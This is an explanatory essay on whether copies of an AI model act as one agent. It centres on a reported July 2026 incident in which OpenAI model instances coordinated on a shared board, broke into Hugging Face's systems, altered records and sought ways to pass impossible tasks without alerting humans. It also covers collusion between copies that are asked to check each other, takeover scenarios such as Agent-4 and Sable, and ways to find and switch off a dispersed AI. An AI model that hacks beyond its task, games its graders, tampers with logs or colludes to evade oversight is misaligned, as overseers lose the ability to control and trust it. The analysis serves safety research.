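There are good reasons to see all this as the work of one agent. About 95% of the instances in the attack ran the same model, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% or so ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The instances shared the aim of finding a general way to pass impossible tasks. METR notes that they often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the instances were so alike.

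Some instances risked their own tasks to help the rest. On 9 July, several were trying to find out why one instance's working environment had crashed and restarted. An instance volunteered to try to crash its own environment, although this might end its run. It announced the experiment and never reported back. Within ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat it.

Later, the coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers for such experiments. They looked for instances that had nearly used up their budgets, and sometimes pressured them. One instance was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it agreed. Another still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it. Others urged it to make the sacrifice, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

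The volunteers gave up a chance of success so that others might succeed, which an instance that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do. They behaved somewhat like the twins whom Arbel and colleagues count as one agent.

But most of the volunteers that METR describes had little to lose. Many had already seen the flag for their task and believed they would fail the second check whatever they did. The instance that first proposed one of these experiments thought its own answer would probably pass. When its turn came, it decided the experiment was too risky and cancelled it minutes before submitting. These cases suggest that instances put their own tasks first and helped others when doing so put little at risk. A few examples can't establish a general rule, and METR did not measure how often instances refused.

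Still, instances regularly shared discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks, and some passed on their notes when their budgets were running out. METR didn't notice instances trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing, and found very few explicit trades of favours.

Cooperation let the instances do some things that a lone instance could not. An instance stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe the scoring. One instance used the board to arrange for others to learn something about the scoring after it had stopped. METR believes the group reached several milestones that one similar instance probably would not have reached, even in a very long run. But the group never found a general way to pass the test in the period METR studied, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

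### Persuasion, quarrels and refusals

The instances had separate contexts, so each knew only what it had seen or read on the board. Even PHASEONE10841 thought that many instances had discovered messaging at the same time, when its own message had inspired most of them. The main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". One instance found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a request to hold off, and suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious.

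The instances also had to persuade each other. One volunteer promised to run a risky experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another instance told it to keep its promise because the result could save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the volunteer wrote that its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness was a reason to go ahead. METR could not confirm whether it ran the experiment.

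On 13 July, an instance accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Some instances then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 published the keys to verify their signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages. They cared most about verifying orders to start or stop an action, which suggests that they didn't assume every message on the board came from an ally.

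A few instances declined to take part in some or all of the attack. One saw what another had done to Hugging Face, called it malicious, and stayed away. Another continued to use its stolen access but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. But many instances recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six instances that considered alerting a human, and none did.

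Disagreement alone doesn't show that the instances were separate agents, since people in a company argue and compete while the company pursues its goals. But a company can make decisions that bind its members, such as through a vote or an order from its chief executive. The board's rules worked only when instances chose to follow them, and no instance had the authority to speak for the rest.

The attack seems to have begun without a collective decision. PHASEONE10841 had suggested looking for access to Hugging Face, and some instances took up the search. After one succeeded and another posted a working version of its method, others joined one by one. The attack was the biggest thing the group did, but its most influential member, the main coordinator, had not made the search a priority. The coordinator sent some assignments once the attack was under way and seems to have lost interest when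 they produced nothing useful.

Many runs ended suddenly on 12 July, and activity dropped. We can't infer much from that drop about how far the group depended on its coordinators, because so many ordinary members stopped with them. If only the coordinators had stopped, we could have looked at whether the others succeeded without them.

### Similar instances with the same problem

A simpler explanation involves no group goal. Nearly identical instances with nearly identical problems will often come up with the same plan, just as thousands of drivers may leave a blocked motorway at the same exit without forming an organisation.

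Several parts of the incident fit this well. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved, so most of the instances that used the board had the same reason to look for another way to pass. OpenAI also found that instances with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join in, as one would expect if each kept searching until it ran out of ordinary options.

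There is also clear evidence that instances had the same ideas independently. Earlier instances had used a similar board in June, and OpenAI erased its messages on 6 July. New instances created another board two days later, and about five hours after that, PHASEONE10841 created the main board without knowing about the other. On the evening of 9 July, one instance set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, a different instance had the same idea, apparently without seeing the first attempt.

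The instances' reasons for joining the attack also fit this explanation. METR had an AI read the transcripts of 100 instances that joined during the busiest hour and label their reasons. An instance could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Instances out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| To gain shared tools or access | 66 |
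| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To restart or replace the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other instances or the group | 21 |

Almost all of these instances wanted something that might help with their own tasks, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully, so the exact numbers may be wrong. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions, while METR concludes that most instances were more interested in how the scoring worked. On either account, an instance could have joined for its own benefit.

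But independent planning explains how this began better than it explains what followed, because the instances influenced each other. Mailboxes became common only after another instance looked at one and copied the idea, and nine of the 30 sampled runs had received work passed down from one coordinator. At least some instances were also willing to help others to their own detriment. They ended their runs early to give others information, which an instance that wanted only to pass its own task would not do.

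Their training may explain that willingness. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, instances without that tool learned to communicate through improvised channels, and the training rewarded them for it. In one of the training runs behind the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that instances were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply. The new board's creators had no access to the old messages, but their weights had been shaped by training in which such boards had been useful.

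Some instances may also have treated requests from other instances as legitimate instructions. A researcher suggested this to METR, which could not investigate it. If they did, an instance that took on a dangerous job might have been obedient rather than devoted to the group.

These explanations can all be partly true. The shared problem gave the instances the same aim, their training made them inclined to help, and the board let them divide the work. Under Arbel and colleagues' definition, the group was a partly unified agent. It pursued one fairly coherent aim for several days, but its members could withdraw, and they seem to have favoured their own tasks when those conflicted with the group's aim.

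Researchers could test this more directly by giving some instances tasks they are likely to solve and putting them on a similar board, inside a secure copy of the test. If these instances also gave up their runs for the others, that would be strong evidence of a group goal. If only those with hopeless tasks volunteered, the common problem would explain most of what happened. METR couldn't try this because it had no access to the internal model. OpenAI has encrypted the model and says its own researchers can't use it either.

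### What the investigators could see

METR's team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. On the first visit, they saw about 285 transcripts, which later turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited them back, and by the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, from instances responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. They didn't discover until that last visit that instances had succeeded in altering records.

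METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations it found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts in which METR found the changes. Neither organisation reports a false record large enough to change the overall account of what happened.

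METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the instances would have done something worse in other circumstances. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under study as 7 to 13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, but the team saw almost nothing from before 7 July. The investigation also excluded later events inside OpenAI's own systems.

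OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but received free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

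Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to summarise them. It made mistakes that the researchers sometimes missed for a while, and it often adopted the point of view of the instance whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an instance's behaviour was plainly deceptive. METR warns that such summaries may have made the instances seem better coordinated than they were. This matters for judging collective agency because the evidence about motives depends much more on the AI's judgement than the evidence about how many messages were sent and who sent them, which is fairly secure.

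The data also cover only instances that used the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 instances, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" could mean, then at most 6% used it. METR can't tell how many of the others never found the board and how many found it but left no trace. The high rate of participation in the attack therefore applies to instances already active on the board, and is weak evidence of how a typical instance of the same model would behave.

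Critics objected to the terms of the investigation soon after METR published its report. Some thought the team was too small and the questions too narrow, and that it was unacceptable to rely on a model that might have a reason to protect the others. Others pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice with more data. One critic praised the researchers' work but argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could remove material from the report and decide whether to invite them again. This critic suggested that lawmakers should consider requiring companies to give neutral investigators full access and editorial control after a serious incident if they won't do so voluntarily.

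## Copies of one model: one agent or many

Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks that grow from a single root system and share the same genes. It can be counted as one organism or as many trees, since a forester can cut down one trunk without felling the others. Kulveit argues in *The Pando Problem* that individuality in AI systems is often more like this than like individuality in people. Copies of a model have the same weights, but a user can end one conversation without affecting the rest.

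A person's body, mind and ambitions go together, so we rarely need to ask which of them is the individual. In an AI they can be separate, and Kulveit describes several levels at which someone might look for the individual. The last column of the table shows what would end the individual at each level.

| Level | What the individual is | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | One instance with its own context | Deleting the context |
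| Character | A stable personality, such as Claude's | Nobody running or training any model to produce it |
| Weights | The trained model, in every copy | Deleting every copy of the file |
| Model family | Successive versions with a similar name and character | The developer abandoning the whole line |

The character and the weights are separate because one set of weights can support several characters. Kulveit imagines that Claude's weights could also produce a sneaky character named Fraud. A developer with enough data could probably also train a different model to behave like Claude. Kulveit had ChatGPT 4.5 write a story in which a chatbot suggests that a user save their conversations and train a freely available model on them. Guarding only the weights file would not stop a character from leaving this way.

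Kulveit thinks people make two opposite mistakes when they treat an AI as a human-like individual. They may expect too much consistency, and conclude from a model's behaviour in an artificial ethical dilemma that it has a lasting goal. They may also overlook cooperation between AIs they consider separate. Some safety plans rely on AIs competing or checking each other's work, so they depend on which AIs are separate agents. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. It is easy to stage a fight but hard to have a real one, because you know too much about what each hand will do. If two copies of a model are like the two hands, a developer who asks one to check the other may get a staged check.

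### What models say they are

For a 2026 paper on AI identity, Kulveit and co-authors studied how models describe themselves. *Models differ in identity propensities* reports two of the experiments. In the first, the researchers gave each model a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of its context) that described what the model was. They then told the model that its identity might change and asked it to rate seven descriptions from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). The descriptions came in random order with neutral labels, and the model had to give reasons before rating them. The table shows the averages for 15 models, leaving out each model's rating of the description it already had.

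| Description | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The trained weights | +0.59 |
| The trained weights, in different words | +0.58 |
| A stable character | +0.58 |
| A professional role | −0.02 |
| Membership of a research project across several companies | −0.81 |
| A set of rules and formatting instructions | −0.96 |
| The trained weights, with contradictions added | −1.72 |

Rewording a description made almost no difference, so the models were responding to its meaning.

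In the second experiment, 13 models chose among six coherent descriptions: the conversation, the weights, the character, the model family, the collective of all running instances, and the model together with its tools and memory. A seventh prompt described the model only as an AI assistant. Models that started with this prompt preferred another description 84% of the time, and 11 of the 13 rated character highest.

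But models that started with any of the six fuller descriptions usually defended it. They rated it between 4.49 and 4.96 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and put it first 75–96% of the time. Models given the bare prompt found the conversation the least attractive of the six, but models assigned it rated it 4.95, almost the same as models assigned a character rated theirs. The assigned description accounted for 15–55% of the variation in ratings, depending on the model, and the appeal of the description offered accounted for 22–55%.

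The models' ratings differed most for the collective. GPT-4o rated it 3.36 with the bare prompt, while GPT-5.2 never ranked it first, even when the researchers had assigned it that identity. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that OpenAI trained later models to resist personas that spread between chats, and that this training also made them reject the idea of a collective. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so the ratings may partly reflect company policy.

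An independent follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, tested five models with contradictory versions of all six descriptions. Each coherent description scored higher on average than its contradictory version. But in 36 of 48 set-ups, models that started with a contradictory description gave it their highest average rating. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes explained them away, for instance by deciding that the experimenter had planted them and that it could ignore them. If a model will endorse a description that cannot be true, its endorsement is weak evidence of what the model is.

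The 2026 paper makes the stronger claim that telling an AI to identify with a different level can change its actions as much as giving it a different goal. If so, developers can partly choose whether copies act as one. The ratings alone cannot show this, because no instance had to give up anything for another. Some of OpenAI's instances made such a sacrifice in July 2026, although GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, had never put the collective first. These were different models, but the contrast is a reason to trust what instances do more than how they describe themselves.

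### Many conversations in one computation

Even a single conversation is hard to separate from the others. In DeepSeek's service, one chip held the memory of 88 conversations and processed tokens from many more in the same batch. This sharing leads Shiller to ask whether a cluster contains many minds or at most one. The question is a problem for computationalist functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on carrying out the right computation. Shiller develops both answers using philosophical debates about personal identity.

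DeepSeek's cluster could be seen as many agents or as one. We can trace each reply from token to token, its keys and values stay separate, and it could continue if all the other users left. If we count these separate computations, 88 conversations could be 88 minds. But the hardware can also be seen as one machine that multiplies large batches of numbers, and because most of its parts serve every conversation, it doesn't divide into 88 minds on this view.

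The dispute depends partly on whether a system needs parts of its own. In an article in *Philosophy of AI*, Shiller discusses a definition under which the parts that do a system's important work must belong mainly to that system. He considers RANDOM.ORG, a service that always uses the same receivers and circuits to turn atmospheric noise into random numbers. If many programs rely on the service, its receivers and circuits do not belong mainly to any of them. By the same test, the chips that run DeepSeek's experts would not belong mainly to any one conversation.

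However many minds the chip contains, two conversations on it can coordinate only through something they learned in training or a channel between them.

### Why copies might act as one

Copies of a model share the same training, so if that training has given the model a general aim, such as avoiding changes to its weights, every copy is likely to have it. Developers also have reasons to connect the copies. *AGIs as collectives* argues that people will want to copy an AGI many times and let the copies share what they learn, and that it may be useful to think of the whole group as one AGI. The copies may also connect themselves. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries that as agents become more capable, they will increasingly create their own channels and form an "ad hoc collective".

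Copies may be able to coordinate without communicating, because they can predict each other. Kulveit explains this with evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world, including what similar agents will choose.

Suppose a developer separately asks two copies whether the other has cheated. If both stay silent, each gets 3 points. If only one informs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both inform, each gets 1. A copy that treats the other's answer as already settled should inform, because this earns it more whatever the other does. But a copy that follows evidential decision theory asks how likely the other is to make the same choice. If that probability is p, the copy expects

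- 3p points from staying silent
- p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p points from informing.

Silence is better when p is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

Each copy's goal in this example is to earn points only for itself, and the two never communicate. They can still collude, so separate goals do not guarantee that copies will check each other honestly. The example does not show whether real models would reason this way. Kulveit also thinks that different models with similar training could coordinate like this, if each expects the others to act in a certain way and takes that as a reason to do the same.

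*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) gives another argument, based on economics. Large firms can spread fixed costs over more sales, yet firms stop growing at some point. Dai attributes this to coordination costs, which rise faster than the number of employees. Ten people form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950. Many of these costs arise because people want different things. Employees may hide information or work for their own promotion, so the firm has to monitor them and design incentives.

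A firm whose workers were all AGIs loyal to the chief executive would avoid those costs and could grow much larger. Looking only at output, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. He thought some countries might nationalise their industries and put them under one AGI to outcompete the rest.

*What fully automated firms will look like* goes further, predicting that a firm of AI copies will look from outside like a unified intelligence that preserves and considers everything its millions of copies know. This is much less plausible, at least for current models. Dai's argument applies only to coordination problems caused by different values, and copies with the same values still have to find out what the others know. DeepSeek's instances write far more than any one of them could read, and the centralised teams that Kim and colleagues tested needed many extra turns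 even though their members shared a task. The copies in a firm could therefore agree completely about its aims while most of them knew little about what the others were doing.

### Why copies might not share a goal

Dai's AGIs are loyal to the same person, whereas copies of a commercial model work for many people, and their goals may depend on whose task they are doing.

Suppose the buyer and the seller of a house each use an instance of the same model to negotiate. Training has taught both instances to get a good result for "my user". The buyer's instance pushes the price down and the seller's pushes it up, although their weights are identical. Philosophers call a word such as "my" indexical, because what it refers to depends on who uses it. A goal such as "speed up AI research" contains no indexical, so every copy with that goal wants the same outcome and has a reason to help the others.

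The kind of goal a model learns probably depends on how developers reward it. Scoring each instance on its own task encourages it to put that task first, while scoring instances jointly encourages them to help the group. Most of the volunteers in the July 2026 incident had little chance of passing their own tests, which fits an indexical goal combined with some willingness to help.

Different contexts can also make copies differ. Two instances may both want to release a program safely but disagree because only one has found a flaw, and a message about the flaw can settle that disagreement. A difference in character is harder to settle, since the right prompt can make the same weights produce Claude or Fraud. Different contexts also make copies less reliable at predicting each other. In the example with the two informers, a copy that had read something the other hadn't might no longer be 71%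 sure that they would make the same choice.

Later training could separate copies more permanently. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* describes AIs that fork, merge and pass on skills by copying weights, so that one copy's mastery of contract law becomes available to the others in milliseconds. A commenter doubts that this would work once AIs learn continually. The doubt is reasonable, because a change to the weights that helps one copy may not help another that has changed in different ways. DiLoCo's copies merge well after training separately for hundreds of steps, but they start every round from the same weights. Copies that had spent a year learning different jobs would be much harder to merge, and the training might have changed their goals as well as their skills.

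Copies are therefore most likely to act as a single agent when their goal doesn't depend on whose task each is doing, they keep exchanging information, and they don't train separately for long. Two well-known stories of AI catastrophe rely on these conditions in different ways.

### Agent-4: a group that none of its members betrays

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about a race to build superintelligence, a company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The staff say "Agent-4 thinks that" when they mean the whole group. *AI 2027* defends this usage by arguing that the copies are far more alike than the members of any human organisation and have few internal factions.

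In the fictional scenario AI 2027, single copies of the AI system Agent-4 do not mind being shut down. The company OpenBrain routinely stops copies during research, and resisting would get in the way of the work. But the group as a whole, and medium-sized divisions within it, try to survive and gain resources, as companies and bureaucracies do. Agent-4 was supposed to follow OpenBrain's rules, but its training mostly rewarded success at tasks. It secretly plans to make its successor, Agent-5, serve the Agent-4 group instead of the company. It stays in OpenBrain's data centres while it does this, because escaping would risk discovery.

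The plan needs copies that care about the group's future and will not reveal the secret. Suppose all 300,000 know of the plan, and each has an independent chance of one in 100,000 of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 5%.

The scenario avoids this problem if the copies' choices are so closely linked that when one stays silent, nearly all do. That is more plausible for copies with identical weights than for 300,000 people. Fewer copies might also need to know. In the July 2026 incident, METR found no instance that alerted a human, although those instances had already chosen to communicate on a board.

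The scenario explains well why a copy might not fear shutdown, but that alone wouldn't make it loyal to the group. A copy that cares only about finishing its task could be indifferent to its own future and to Agent-4's. *AI 2027* explains the loyalty by giving all the copies shared goals, such as advancing AI research, which the group's survival helps them achieve. If each copy instead had an indexical goal, such as finishing its own task, a copy assigned to find security threats might do so best by reporting the others.

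Agent-5 requires even more unity. Its 400,000 copies share a memory bank and work as a "near-perfect hive mind". Some run on separate, extra-secure machines and are specially trained to keep government secrets, yet they still find ways to pass useful secrets to the rest. For this to happen, their loyalty has to survive both the separation and the training.

Even if Agent-4's copies were perfectly unified, they could still face rival AIs of similar power. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain dominates the race in the United States, but AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a world in which two other American companies are only a month behind.

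### Sable: a goal that survives the escape

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) tells the story of Sable, an AI that a fictional company runs on 200,000 GPUs. Sable performs better when more chips work in parallel, and it does much of its reasoning in numbers that people cannot read. It secretly copies itself onto computers outside the company, where it gathers money and power.

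While Sable runs at the company, fast links could let its parts share much more than text, so it is fairly easy to picture them as one mind. This is harder after the escape, because the copies outside would have slower connections, different contexts and different jobs, such as earning money or recruiting people. The company could also keep training the copies it still had.

Sable's story therefore depends on every copy keeping the same goal after they separate. If each copy only wanted to finish its own task, the escaped copies might stop cooperating once their tasks conflicted, and those still at the company would have little reason to protect them. Copies that all wanted the same lasting change in the world could work towards it with few messages, even if they no longer thought as one mind.

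## Locating and switching off an AI spread over many machines

If an AI like Sable copied itself onto computers around the world, switching off one data centre would not stop it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, examines three measures that might: exploding nuclear weapons in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing software to fight the AI. The paper considers only steps that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

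### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre. That would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components connected to it.

Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce it tenfold, so the same antenna would receive only 50 volts. Large data centres may be especially well shielded, so the pulse might not damage the computers most useful to the AI. Vermeer thinks the only way to know how many machines would fail is to set off a real pulse.

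Each explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that the United States would need 50 to 100 explosions to cover its own mainland, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. It would have to space them out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

The pulses might do more damage to power grids than to servers. Both the AI and the people fighting it would lose electricity, and an AI with backups or shielded robots might recover first. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts this option is viable, and notes that authorities could cut the power instead if they knew which data centres the AI was using.

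### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. One method is to disrupt routing. Networks constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and if all the companies that run the internet's backbone withdrew this information at once, nearly every address would become unreachable. But the United States would have to control almost all of these companies at the same time, and most are probably based abroad.

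It could more easily disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also bypass the system by using the numerical addresses directly.

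Cutting physical connections would be more thorough but much harder. The internet has over 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. The remaining traffic could still travel through smaller exchanges, private cables and satellites.

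Any effective internet shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services and the control systems of power stations and factories. It would contain the AI, but the AI would still be running on the machines it had already reached. People would have to find those machines without using the internet.

### Software that fights the AI

Vermeer considers software more likely to work, but nobody has built it yet. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would remove the rogue AI from each machine where it found it.

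The defenders would have an important advantage in computing power, because a government could give its own AI whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to take its computing power from many scattered and defended machines. But a defending AI free enough to beat a capable opponent might also escape human control. Its makers could build in a way to switch it off, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

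Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is reliable, and that governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and planning for one together. His doubts apply to emergency measures by a single country. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. Governments would probably try these first, and many countries could take them together if they had agreed on a plan. His scenario also begins after the AI has spread worldwide, so we can't learn from it how hard it would be for an AI to spread that far.

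### The hardware a dispersed AI would need

Suppose an AI model has a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it needs about 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of memory, plus more for its contexts.

| Machine | Memory | Machines needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Home computer | 16 GB | 63 |
| Server with eight H100 chips | 640 GB | 2 |
| Server with eight of the newer chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks | 1,536 GB | 1 |

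The model could therefore be split across dozens of home computers, each holding a small part, or run as a full copy on one or two powerful servers. The difference matters a lot for anyone trying to stop it.

A model split across many computers would be slow and fragile. If every token had to pass through 63 computers, with a 20-millisecond delay at each step, the model would take about 1.3 seconds per token and more than ten minutes for a 500-token reply. It would also stop if any one of them failed. If each were switched on and connected 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 63 would be available only about 4% of the time (0.95^63). Spare computers could hold copies of each part, but the AI would then have to control and coordinate more machines.

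Full copies avoid these problems but need much better hardware. One copy would need two H100 servers, which would cost about $75 an hour, or $55,000 a month, at the price Xia and colleagues gave for Amazon's servers. A thousand copies would cost $55 million a month, unless the AI used stolen computing power. Some large models can run on cheaper machines. DeepSeek's V3 ran on a $10,000 server, but that is still far more than most people spend on a home computer.

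| Measure | One model stretched over home computers | Full copies on separate servers |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to one building | Stops the model if no spare computer elsewhere holds the missing part | Stops only the copies in that building |
| Shutting down the internet | Stops the model, because every token has to cross the network | Leaves each copy running alone |
| Removing the AI from machines one by one | Succeeds once every computer with a particular part is clean | Succeeds only when every copy is gone |

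An internet shutdown would work best against the weaker kind of dispersed AI. Full copies with the same lasting goal could carry on separately, although they would have trouble earning money, attacking other computers or learning what the other copies were doing.

Finding every copy would be difficult. Suppose investigators had a 99% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies. They would miss ten on average, and the chance of finding all 1,000 would be about one in 23,000. But ten copies can do far less than 1,000, and they would need more servers before they could rebuild. Investigators can therefore greatly reduce the AI's power without removing every copy, provided they keep finding copies faster than it makes new ones.

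### Whether current AIs could copy themselves

To spread without human help, an AI would have to obtain its own weights, acquire money or computing power, set up a working copy and keep that copy running. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tested seven models on 20 groups of tasks that require these skills. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of groups fell to nine. Every model failed a test that imitated the identity checks banks use.

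The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models reached more than 60% by summer 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at setting up copies and keeping them running.

The institute warned that models were still "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tests were simplified, and outside them an AI would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of success at each of four steps, for example, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each attempt would give people another chance to catch it. The institute had also seen no evidence that models tried to copy themselves unprompted.

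These results are more than a year old and probably understate what the best models of autumn 2026 can do, because models have since learned to complete much longer tasks. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that instances of OpenAI's models could break into a real company's systems. But they weren't looking for computers to run on, so the attack provides little evidence about whether they could have kept copies of themselves running.

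### Limits on training and limits on clusters

Governments could also try to control which AIs people create. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements, explains that a rule can limit either the total number of operations in a training run or the hardware's speed in operations per second.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model must evaluate the model's safety and have testers try to make it misbehave. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, whether they take place at one site or a thousand.

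Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, propose much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility.

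The limit on clusters is meant to make the limit on training enforceable. At the speed Meta measured for Llama 3, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a developer who stayed below the cluster limit at a single site could hardly break the ban. But a developer with 100 such sites could perform them in a few weeks if the sites worked together perfectly. The ban on the training run would still apply, but none of the sites would have to register.

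Training Covenant-72B, for example, took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, well below the European threshold but enough to require approval under the draft treaty. Each participant needed at least eight B200 chips, which together have roughly the computing power of 18 H100s, so each would also have slightly exceeded the cluster limit.

Spreading out a training run also wastes computing power, so a limit on the total used would apply to less capable models. If Epoch AI is right that a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing, matching a model trained centrally with 2 × 10^24 operations would take 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold.

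### Whether a developer could stay hidden

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate the cost of breaking these limits with small, unregistered clusters and ordinary internet connections. Rahman works at MIRI, the institute that proposed the draft treaty the paper criticizes. The table includes a California law that applies from 10^26 operations.

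| Rule | Threshold | Estimated hardware cost | Centralised training that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The costs rise steeply, because the copies of the model at different sites diverge and small clusters lack the memory for a model of the best size. Reaching the Californian threshold would cost more than 120 times as much as reaching the European one but give only about three times as much useful training.

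Rahman's figures don't support his conclusion that developers could use this method to train models as capable as the current frontier. The $3.8 billion project would produce a model about as good as one trained centrally with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took more than 20 times as many operations. The result is more worrying for the draft treaty, because its limit is so low that a developer could break it for less than $2 million.

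The simulation also goes far beyond what anyone has tested. Rahman based his main estimates of lost efficiency on models with at most 16 billion weights and 16 replicas, then extended them to up to 250 times as many replicas. He considers it a robust finding that developers could cross the thresholds, but says the exact figures above 10^26 operations are very uncertain.

He also assumes that a developer would train for up to two years. Normally this would be a mistake, because a rival who started later with better chips, software and funding would overtake the run. The longest worthwhile run is about

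T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. Under the treaty, progress would slow down, and Rahman estimates that T would rise to about two years. A treaty that worked well would therefore give anyone who broke it more time.

A longer run would also give investigators more time. If they had a 5% chance of discovering a project each month, they would catch 26% within six months and 71% within two years. Rahman calculates that a developer could pass the thresholds even in six months, although with a worse model.

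Transformer argues that secret training is less practical than it sounds. A few large companies own most of the chips, so governments have few owners to watch. Cloud companies can see how much computing their customers use, and could share this information so that nobody could hide a large run by splitting it between providers. Transformer also argues that each data centre would still be too big to hide. That is true of the large campuses that might train a leading model, but not of much smaller sites, since 16 H100s fit in two servers. The argument about ownership is more convincing, because a secret project would still have to get its chips from somewhere.

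The largest AI projects use specialised and expensive chips, so a rule aimed at them would not need to cover every home computer. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* considers it unlikely that training will move to personal devices, though it expects spread-out training to weaken compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the opposing view of a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI runs on the same dispersed computing as everything else, so governing it would require total control of the world's computers. This would be a good objection to a rule that did cover every home computer.

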